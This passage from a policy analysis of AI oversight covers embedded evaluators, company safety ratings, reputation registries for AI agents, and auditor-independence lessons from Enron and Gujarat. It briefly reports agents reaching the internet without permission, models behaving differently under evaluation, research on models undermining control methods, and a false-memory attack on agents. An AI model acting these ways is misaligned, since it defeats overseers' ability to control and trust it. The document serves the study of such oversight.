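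Reports from developers would still give only their own version of events. MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, describes a coalition's request for the government to investigate the intrusion with help from independent auditors. According to The Decoder, METR proposed broader independent inquiries into why agents misbehave, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Aviation investigators work similarly, but they have a legal right to the wreckage and records.

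### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a developer could notice problems before they become incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would place such evaluators in frontier laboratories. Anthropic had already pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

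OpenAI's first version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. The team will examine training, tests and the models that OpenAI uses internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

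The restrictions mainly limit conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

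Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. The pilot addresses the largest gap in outside oversight, because Apollo can study models that the public never sees. It is less likely to uncover concerns like those the two employees raised with executives before the Hugging Face intrusion. To discuss a similar worry with evaluators today, an employee would have to be on the approved list or let OpenAI know about the conversation, only weeks after the company dismissed the man who had been METR's main contact.

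Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses it a document or an interview, readers of Apollo's report may at least learn that something is missing. A law of the kind Amodei proposes could also stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access when the findings became awkward. To improve on the pilot, the law would also have to give evaluators the right to speak to any employee in private.

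## Public ratings of AI companies and of AI agents

Public facts about AI developers are scattered across system cards, court filings, news reports and letters from legislators, and a hospital choosing an AI supplier is unlikely to read them all. A public rating collects these facts and condenses them into a grade that a buyer, investor or job applicant can act on. It also helps readers compare developers. A buyer who learns that a developer has no public whistleblowing policy may not know whether that is unusual, but a rating of nine developers can show that two have published one.

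In the condition for honesty, a rating mainly increases s, the share of trust-dependent profit that a company loses after a breach, because it helps more people hear of the breach and understand it. It increases q, the chance of detection, only if the raters uncover something new.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on safety. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. This is the fourth edition of a rating that Hardin (2024) announced in *AI Safety Index Released*, when it covered six companies. The institute produced the July 2026 grades in four steps:

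1. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions.
2. They sorted the evidence into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
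3. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight each indicator deserved.
4. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

The table shows the results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition from a year earlier.

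| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not graded | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | No |
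| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

No company earned more than a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

That criticism hardly shows in Anthropic's overall score, which is slightly higher than it was before the company dropped its pledge. Its B- for safety frameworks is still the best of the nine. Averaging also limits how much a single failure can lower the overall score. If the reviewers had cut Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from B- to D-, its overall score would have fallen by a third of a point, to 2.33, and it would have kept both its C+ and first place. A customer who cares mainly about whether a company keeps its promises therefore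 needs the domain grades and the reviewers' comments as well as the overall score.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. If five experts graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a single step, its overall score would rise by about 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the institute marks this as a fall from the company's C+ the previous winter. Two of the nine indicators for current harms are new, so part of any change since the last edition may come from changes to the test.

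### What the graders could not see

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no answers, though the reviewers also criticised its Grok chatbot for reportedly producing sexual images of children. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more to credit and is itself an indicator.

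OpenAI's grade for risk assessment shows how much a rating depends on earlier detection. The seven expert reviewers gave the company a C+, the joint highest grade in that domain, and two of them considered its coverage of risks the broadest. Evidence collection closed days after a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission. Only the company's staff knew about this at the time, and the public did not learn of it until August, so the reviewers could not lower the grade for it.

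The institute is also an advocate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The scoring partly reflects this outlook. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A reader who thinks such a ban unwise would not want a company to lose credit for refusing to sign. The institute publishes its evidence, so readers can apply their own weights, but it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

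Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights, because their customers choose and add the safety controls. The complaint has some merit, since one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard once users have the weights. But Mistral also received an F for governance, and a company that releases weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek release model weights too, and all three scored higher.

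### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts

A second rating measures only how much companies publish. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. Two researchers judged every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. This method relies much less on personal judgement than the AI Safety Index does.

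The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, the highest score ever, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which both sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, neither company shares anything about its training data, its models' risks or any steps it takes to reduce them.

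Scores fell in 2025 partly because the test was harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several stricter. They also added four companies, including the two that came last. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, shows that seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, including Meta (down 29) and Mistral (down 37).

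A high score is not evidence of safety. A company earns the point for risk thresholds by publishing them, even if they are so lax that no model would cross them. In some cases it can earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's record score was for a model that IBM estimated cost $10 million to build. It is easier to be open about such a model than about one whose design competitors want to copy and whose abilities could help criminals.

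Eight companies appear in both the transparency index and the safety index, in broadly similar order (the rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order). This may be because careful companies publish more, but both ratings also rely heavily on public documents, which would produce some agreement whatever the companies did in private. DeepSeek is the main exception. It scored 32 for transparency, only three points behind OpenAI, because it explained much about how it built its model, but it received an F for safety and has no published safety framework.

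### Whether ratings change what companies do

The best evidence that a rating changes companies' conduct concerns the security of model weights. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing about how they protect their weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found adequate disclosures from eight of 13 companies, and they report that some made those disclosures in response to the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the size of the effect. But the companies that responded to the index did publish something they had previously withheld, despite the common argument that publishing it would weaken security.

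AI21 Labs scored 25 in 2023, near the bottom, and responded by disclosing more. It scored 75 the next year, and about half of those points came from information it had not published before. Other companies also disclosed more in 2024, publishing new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. That year the researchers began asking companies to write reports addressing each indicator, so the companies knew which disclosures would earn points.

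Much of this disclosure was clearly made to raise the score. In 2025 the researchers sent every company its provisional result and invited a response. The average score then rose by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average. Some responses corrected the researchers' mistakes, while others added facts that the companies had not thought worth publishing until they saw a score of zero. The public benefits from a true disclosure whatever the motive, but a company that works through a list of indicators may neglect dangers that the list omits. The AI Safety Index has a similar weakness. It gave four companies without a safety framework some credit for signing safety commitments that one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

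It is much harder to find a company that strengthened a test or a safeguard because of a low grade. Two changes between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index look promising at first:

- In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only major developer with a public whistleblowing policy, and the institute criticised Anthropic, among others, for not having one. Anthropic has since published its policy. But campaigners had asked for this as well, and California's new law required large developers to set up internal reporting channels.
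- Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. The institute itself connects the wave of new frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half the companies now answer it. Tegmark has an interest in that conclusion, and participation has stopped growing. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered the previous winter, and five of nine answered in 2026. The transparency researchers lost far more cooperation, as the share of companies that agreed to write reports for them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

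A company can refuse to take part because a poor rating by itself carries no penalty. Wan and colleagues found that five of the largest developers ranked in the middle of their list, and suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing position but gain little from a high one. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer trained and tested the model. If that explains the gap, a few large customers who demand answers may achieve more than a published ranking.

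### Reputation scores for AI agents

Engineers are also building ratings for individual AI agents, some of which can now hire other agents and pay them without a human approving each step. An agent that needs a translation, for example, may find hundreds of unfamiliar agents offering one and need a way to choose among them.

ERC-8004 is a technical standard for this purpose. It went live in January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, explain its three parts:

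- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can leave a score, with labels for what it measures and an optional link to proof of payment.
- The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put it into operation by mid-May 2026.

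A client looks up an agent's number and past feedback, hires the agent, and then scores it, much as an eBay buyer would. Xiong and colleagues examined all registrations and feedback on the three busiest blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
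| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts were originally funded from the same source. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that the reviewers are connected, because unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. The lack of evidence behind the feedback is harder to explain. On Base, only 6% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that clients normally use to pay these agents.

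Manipulating a score also costs very little. If an agent has ten ratings that average 80, ten extra ratings of 100 would raise its average to 90. A single rating of 190 would do the same, because the registry does not limit scores to 100. The typical agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of posting one false score. Even honest scores are hard to interpret, since some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and a few enter an agent's revenue in dollars.

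ERC-8004's designers warn against averaging all the feedback and expect other services to filter out unreliable reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems needed to rate reviewers do not exist yet. They recommend tying each score to a verified payment, using medians instead of averages, and making it more expensive to influence scores when more is at stake. These changes would make the feedback more honest, but they would not guarantee that the agent a client later hires is the same one that earned the feedback.

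### Eight preconditions for a working reputation

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that a reputation system cannot solve this second problem. Drawing on biology, game theory and economics, the paper lists eight conditions that such a system needs. The table's third column summarises its case that agents built on language models do not meet these conditions. The last column applies the same conditions to a frontier developer.

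| Condition | What it requires | AI agent | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings apply to the same entity | The name stays while the parts change | Met |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | New instructions can change behaviour at once | Partly met |
| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other again | The operator can replace the agent between deals | Mostly met |
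| Memory | The entity and the community remember | Operators can erase or edit its memory | Met |
| Observability | Others can see or learn of its conduct | It may behave differently under test | Weakly met |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts enough to change conduct | Punishment leaves no lasting trace in the model | Depends on counterparties |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | A new identity costs almost nothing | Met |
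| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Each agent works within its own context | Met, with a complication |

They argue that an agent combines a language model with written instructions, stored memories and permission to use certain tools, and that its operator can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. Suppose a company runs a travel-booking agent on an expensive model until it has thousands of good reviews, then switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. The old reviews stay attached to the name. An operator whose agent has a bad record can delete the agent and register an identical one, and a fraudster can copy a trusted agent's behaviour and alter the copy.

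Outsiders can change an agent too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98% success, using only ordinary queries. A hijacked agent with a good rating is more dangerous than an unknown one, because other agents and people trust it. Hu and colleagues also worry that scores shift blame from the operator, whom a regulator could punish, to a number that nobody is responsible for.

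They compare agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, in whom several personalities share one body. Courts have long disagreed about whether one personality should answer for what another did. They consider agents a harder case because an agent doesn't even have a body to connect its different versions.

### Rating the operator instead

An agent may not need to care about its score if its operator does. Product reviews work this way, since bad reviews of a kettle give its manufacturer a reason to build better kettles. The operator of the travel-booking agent remembers past complaints, loses money when customers leave, and decides which model to use. If customers rated the operator, the switch to the cheaper model would damage the operator's own record.

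Hu and colleagues reply that a kettle, unlike an agent, stays the same after the reviews appear, and that its manufacturer is liable for defects. They accept that holding operators responsible works for current services run by an identifiable company. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because the person at the top of the chain would take the blame for decisions they did not understand or control. It fails completely for agents that have no owner, such as those that fund their own computing.

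For now, the objection defeats most of their argument. A business that hires a commercial agent can usually find out which company runs it, and that company can meet several conditions that the agent cannot. The argument is much stronger for open registries such as ERC-8004, where an account may reveal nothing about the person or company behind it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a study of blockchain payments between agents, recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, model version and permitted tasks. It says such systems are meant to make particular claims auditable, not to remove the need for trust.

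Hu and colleagues would go further and cryptographically tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change resets its reputation. They would also monitor agents continuously and stop them automatically if they depart from their declared behaviour. By proposing a reset, they implicitly accept that a score carries some information about an unchanged agent. Resets would be awkward in practice, because developers update their models often and a good agent might lose its record every few weeks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change must be to trigger a reset.

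### Which conditions an AI developer meets

Corporations, like AI agents, have no bodies, but Hu and colleagues argue that a company's reputation rests on people who do, such as shareholders who lose money, executives who can face prosecution, and employees who can lose their jobs. A frontier developer clearly meets the conditions for identity and memory, since it keeps records and cannot easily start again under another name. It also deals with the same customers repeatedly, although its leaders may give those future dealings less weight if they expect a race to end soon.

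A company's past conduct is not always a reliable guide to its future conduct. Anthropic kept its pause pledge for less than two and a half years, and xAI fell three places between consecutive editions of the AI Safety Index. A change of leadership, a shortage of money or a rival's release can change how a company behaves, much as new instructions can change how an agent behaves, though a company usually changes more slowly and more people see it happen.

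Developers most resemble the agents they build in how hard they are to observe. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models behaved well under evaluation and differently elsewhere. Outsiders likewise see a developer mainly through documents it prepares for them, and both indexes draw largely on those documents.

Developers respond to sanctions only if someone imposes them. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F in July 2026. In September, xAI's owner, SpaceX, joined the White House pact on the same terms as the companies with the highest grades. When a low grade has no consequences, rivals notice that too, so social learning can work against safety.

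## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they check

Public ratings would be more reliable if an auditor had checked the documents behind them. The September 2026 pact provides for outside auditors. Stan reports that the companies agreed the deadline for hiring them with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. But each company will choose its own auditor, and the pact sets no qualifications for auditors. Outsiders will have to trust that the auditor cares more about its reputation than about keeping the client.

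### Why an auditor should protect its name

A gatekeeper is an intermediary that uses its reputation to vouch for someone else's conduct. Examples include auditors and credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The case for relying on gatekeepers extends Klein and Leffler's argument about price premiums. An auditor's signature is worth paying for only while investors believe it, and a large auditor sells that signature to hundreds of clients. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo (1981) concluded that an auditor with many clients has more to lose by covering up for one of them. Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, reasoned the same way in 1990 when he rejected a claim that an accounting firm had knowingly helped a client commit fraud. He wrote that the fees from one client could not approach what the firm would lose if people thought it hid frauds.

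Suppose an audit firm has 100 equally profitable clients, and one of them threatens to leave unless the firm approves false accounts. Refusing would cost the firm 1% of its yearly profit. If a scandal would cost it 20%, refusing is the more profitable choice when the chance of exposure is above 5%.

The partner in charge of that client is harder to deter than the firm. If half of the partner's income depends on keeping the client, and exposure would cost the partner their entire income, refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure is at least 50%. Delay widens the gap between the partner and the firm. If the scandal would break five years later, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, exposure has to be about 85% likely to deter the partner, but only 8.5% likely to deter the firm. The partner may also have retired by then.

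A company can interview several auditors and hire the most lenient one, so strict auditors lose business even if no client threatens them and every auditor gives an honest opinion.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron from its formation in 1985. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including tax advice and consulting. The total was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose the client. But the position of David Duncan, the Houston partner who led the work, depended on Enron.

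Andersen's staff saw several of the problems. In 1997 they proposed corrections of $51 million to Enron's accounts. Enron refused, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway on the grounds that the amount was not material, although Enron's reported profit that year was only $105 million. Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's advisory group on difficult accounting questions, later objected to how Enron treated some of its deals. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. In February 2001, senior partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its aggressive transactions and the conflict of interest of its finance chief, who ran partnerships that traded with the company. They also noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron as a client.

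Andersen's consulting work for Enron worsened its conflict of interest as auditor. The Powers Report (2002), which Enron's board commissioned, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships at the centre of the scandal. Its auditors were therefore judging arrangements that their own firm had helped to design.

In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Employees of its auditor, Andersen, had meanwhile shredded many Enron documents. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002, many clients left, and a jury convicted the firm in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing remained of a firm that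 had employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had never worked on Enron.

Andersen thus suffered the full penalty that the gatekeeper argument predicts, but the threat of it had not kept the firm honest. Its partners may have thought such a penalty unlikely. In June 2001 Andersen paid a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion, and Andersen kept most of its clients' business. The law professor John Coffee argued in *Understanding Enron* (2002) that court rulings and legislation in the 1990s had made auditors harder to sue just as consulting made clients more valuable. The loss of trust is also hard to separate from the effect of the criminal case, since a convicted firm could not keep auditing listed companies.

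Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms, which made it harder to punish another firm the same way. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted in 2005 that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought they feared reducing the four firms to three.

### The credit-rating agencies before 2008

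Investors paid for credit ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the organisations that issue bonds instead. By the 2000s three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, dominated the business, and their fastest-growing work was rating securities that banks had assembled from thousands of home loans. A bank needed the top rating, triple-A, to sell most of each security, partly because financial rules let other banks hold less capital against triple-A assets. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's revenue from these complex products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's total.

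Issuers could shop for ratings. A bank showed the planned security to several agencies, learned what rating each was likely to give, and paid for a published rating only from those whose answers it liked. A few banks put together most of the securities, so an agency that disappointed one bank could lose many deals. In 2011, a Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin and Tom Coburn published internal emails that show this pressure. In a 2004 email, a Standard & Poor's manager arranged a meeting about adjusting the rating criteria because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals".

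Ratings of mortgage securities proved far less reliable than ratings of corporate bonds ever had. According to the Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The Senate subcommittee found that over 90% of the triple-A securities made in 2006 and 2007 from riskier "subprime" loans fell to junk status.

Ratings shopping explains only part of this. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and investors who paid for their own research made the same mistake. But Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had picked the most generous agency.

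The agencies recovered quickly. Moody's revenue fell by 22% in 2008 and passed its 2007 level in 2011. Standard & Poor's paid $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the Justice Department, the states and a pension fund, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. The same three agencies still dominate the market. All of them had failed in the same way, so investors had no large rival with a better record to turn to, and many rules still required a rating. Frank Partnoy, another law professor, had argued since the 1990s that the agencies were selling a regulatory licence, and that issuers would buy a rating even if nobody believed it because the law attached benefits to having one. AI developers could likewise buy a safety certificate that nobody believed if they were required to have one.

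### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Enron and the mortgage crisis are single episodes with many causes. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of the payment arrangement much more directly. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside firm audit their emissions every year, and the plant normally picks the auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random:

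- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges visited some of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

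Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where an invented figure would be most useful for passing a plant. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they became more truthful only where the new rules applied. Their skills and reputations were the same under both systems, so the change must have come from the incentives.

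Emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system, enough to make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of comparable plants. The largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely. Honest reports probably improved conduct because the regulator was ready to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so their results don't show whether random assignment would work without the central pool or the repeat visits. Emissions are also easier to check than AI safety. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney a few weeks later, whereas an AI auditor has to judge how well a company manages dangers that mostly haven't happened yet. For part of an AI audit, a second team could still do the equivalent of a repeat visit by rerunning a sample of the developer's tests on the same model and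 comparing the results.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

Several proposals would have private bodies check AI developers under government supervision. In the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's version, which she calls "regulatory markets", a government decides what safety outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires developers to buy oversight from one of these regulators. For self-driving cars, for example, the government might set a maximum accident rate and let each private regulator find the cheapest way to keep its clients below that rate. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that supporters use the same arguments about speed and knowledge that are made for voluntary promises, and expect competition to lead the private verifiers to set better standards.

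Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for harm, over customers' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. The government could authorise any number of certifying bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lax.

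Ball would have these bodies examine the whole company instead of individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date. Many of the thresholds legislators had already drafted did not cover the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier. A private body could also pass safety research between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

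The liability shield is worth little if courts would rarely hold developers responsible for misuse anyway, and few companies will then opt in. If courts often would, the certificate may be worth billions, and a developer has a strong reason to look for the body that grants it most easily. Outsiders would pay for that body's mistakes. For example, a hospital that lost its records to a criminal using a certified model could not recover the cost from the developer.

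### The FRONTIER Act, SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot

Legislators have begun to turn these ideas into law, calling the licensed private certifiers "independent verification organisations". The most developed federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under its July text, a developer with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years would have to hire an outside auditor each year to report whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate.

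The verifier's powers would be much wider than those of the auditors in the White House pact:

- It could see unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to disclose any material limit on its access.
- It would cover models that the developer uses only internally.
- It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and to a new under secretary of commerce at the same time.
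- If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend use of the model.

The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report. A company that refused access could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Withholding records for two months might therefore cost it $60 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53.

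Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent it to committee on 23 July, and it is still pending there. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November Lori Trahan, the Democrat who led the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, released a summary of an updated version in a statement that Targeted News Service carried.

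The two versions differ most in how much they restrict state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which lists SB 53 among the laws the provision was aimed at. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Any version Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

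Two rival proposals appeared at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on private verifiers but would require official approval before a developer releases a model. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

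California's SB 813 closely resembled Ball's plan. It would have given a shield from tort liability to developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Its supporters included Fathom, a nonprofit that turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the proposal. AI Frontiers expects similar bills to return, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

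Connecticut has gone furthest with Senate Bill 5, which its governor signed on 27 May, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The law creates a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification bodies. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the pilot's purpose as checking compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and the law requires an outside evaluation with recommendations. The pilot may therefore show whether companies shop for lenient verifiers, but it will reveal less about whether anyone can verify protection against catastrophes.

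### Can a licence keep verifiers honest?

AI Frontiers objects that under most of these plans the developer would choose and pay its verifier, as Enron did with Andersen. A verifier that delays a profitable release may lose the contract to a more lenient competitor.

Defenders answer that the verifier also depends on the government. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the under secretary must find that a verifier is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and must revoke the licence if the models it verified prove inadequately protected. The verifier keeps its licence if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy but the developer failed to act. This gives it a good reason to report problems in writing, a reason Andersen's Houston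 partners lacked.

The bill also bars the developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules would not have protected Enron's investors. Andersen's fee did not depend on a favourable opinion, but giving one made it more likely to keep Enron as a client.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
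|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Independent engineers |
| White House pact, 2026 | The developer | The developer | Nobody named |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer | The under secretary, who can order a new assessment |

Revoking a licence takes away a verifier's whole business, a heavier penalty than the rating agencies ever faced. But the gatekeeper argument depends on a verifier having many clients, and only a few developers are large enough to fall under the bill's verification rule. A verifier with three equal clients loses a third of its income if it offends one. Even if it would lose all its income if its dishonesty were exposed, honesty makes financial sense only when the chance of exposure is at least one in three. For the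 audit firm with 100 clients, the required chance was one in twenty.

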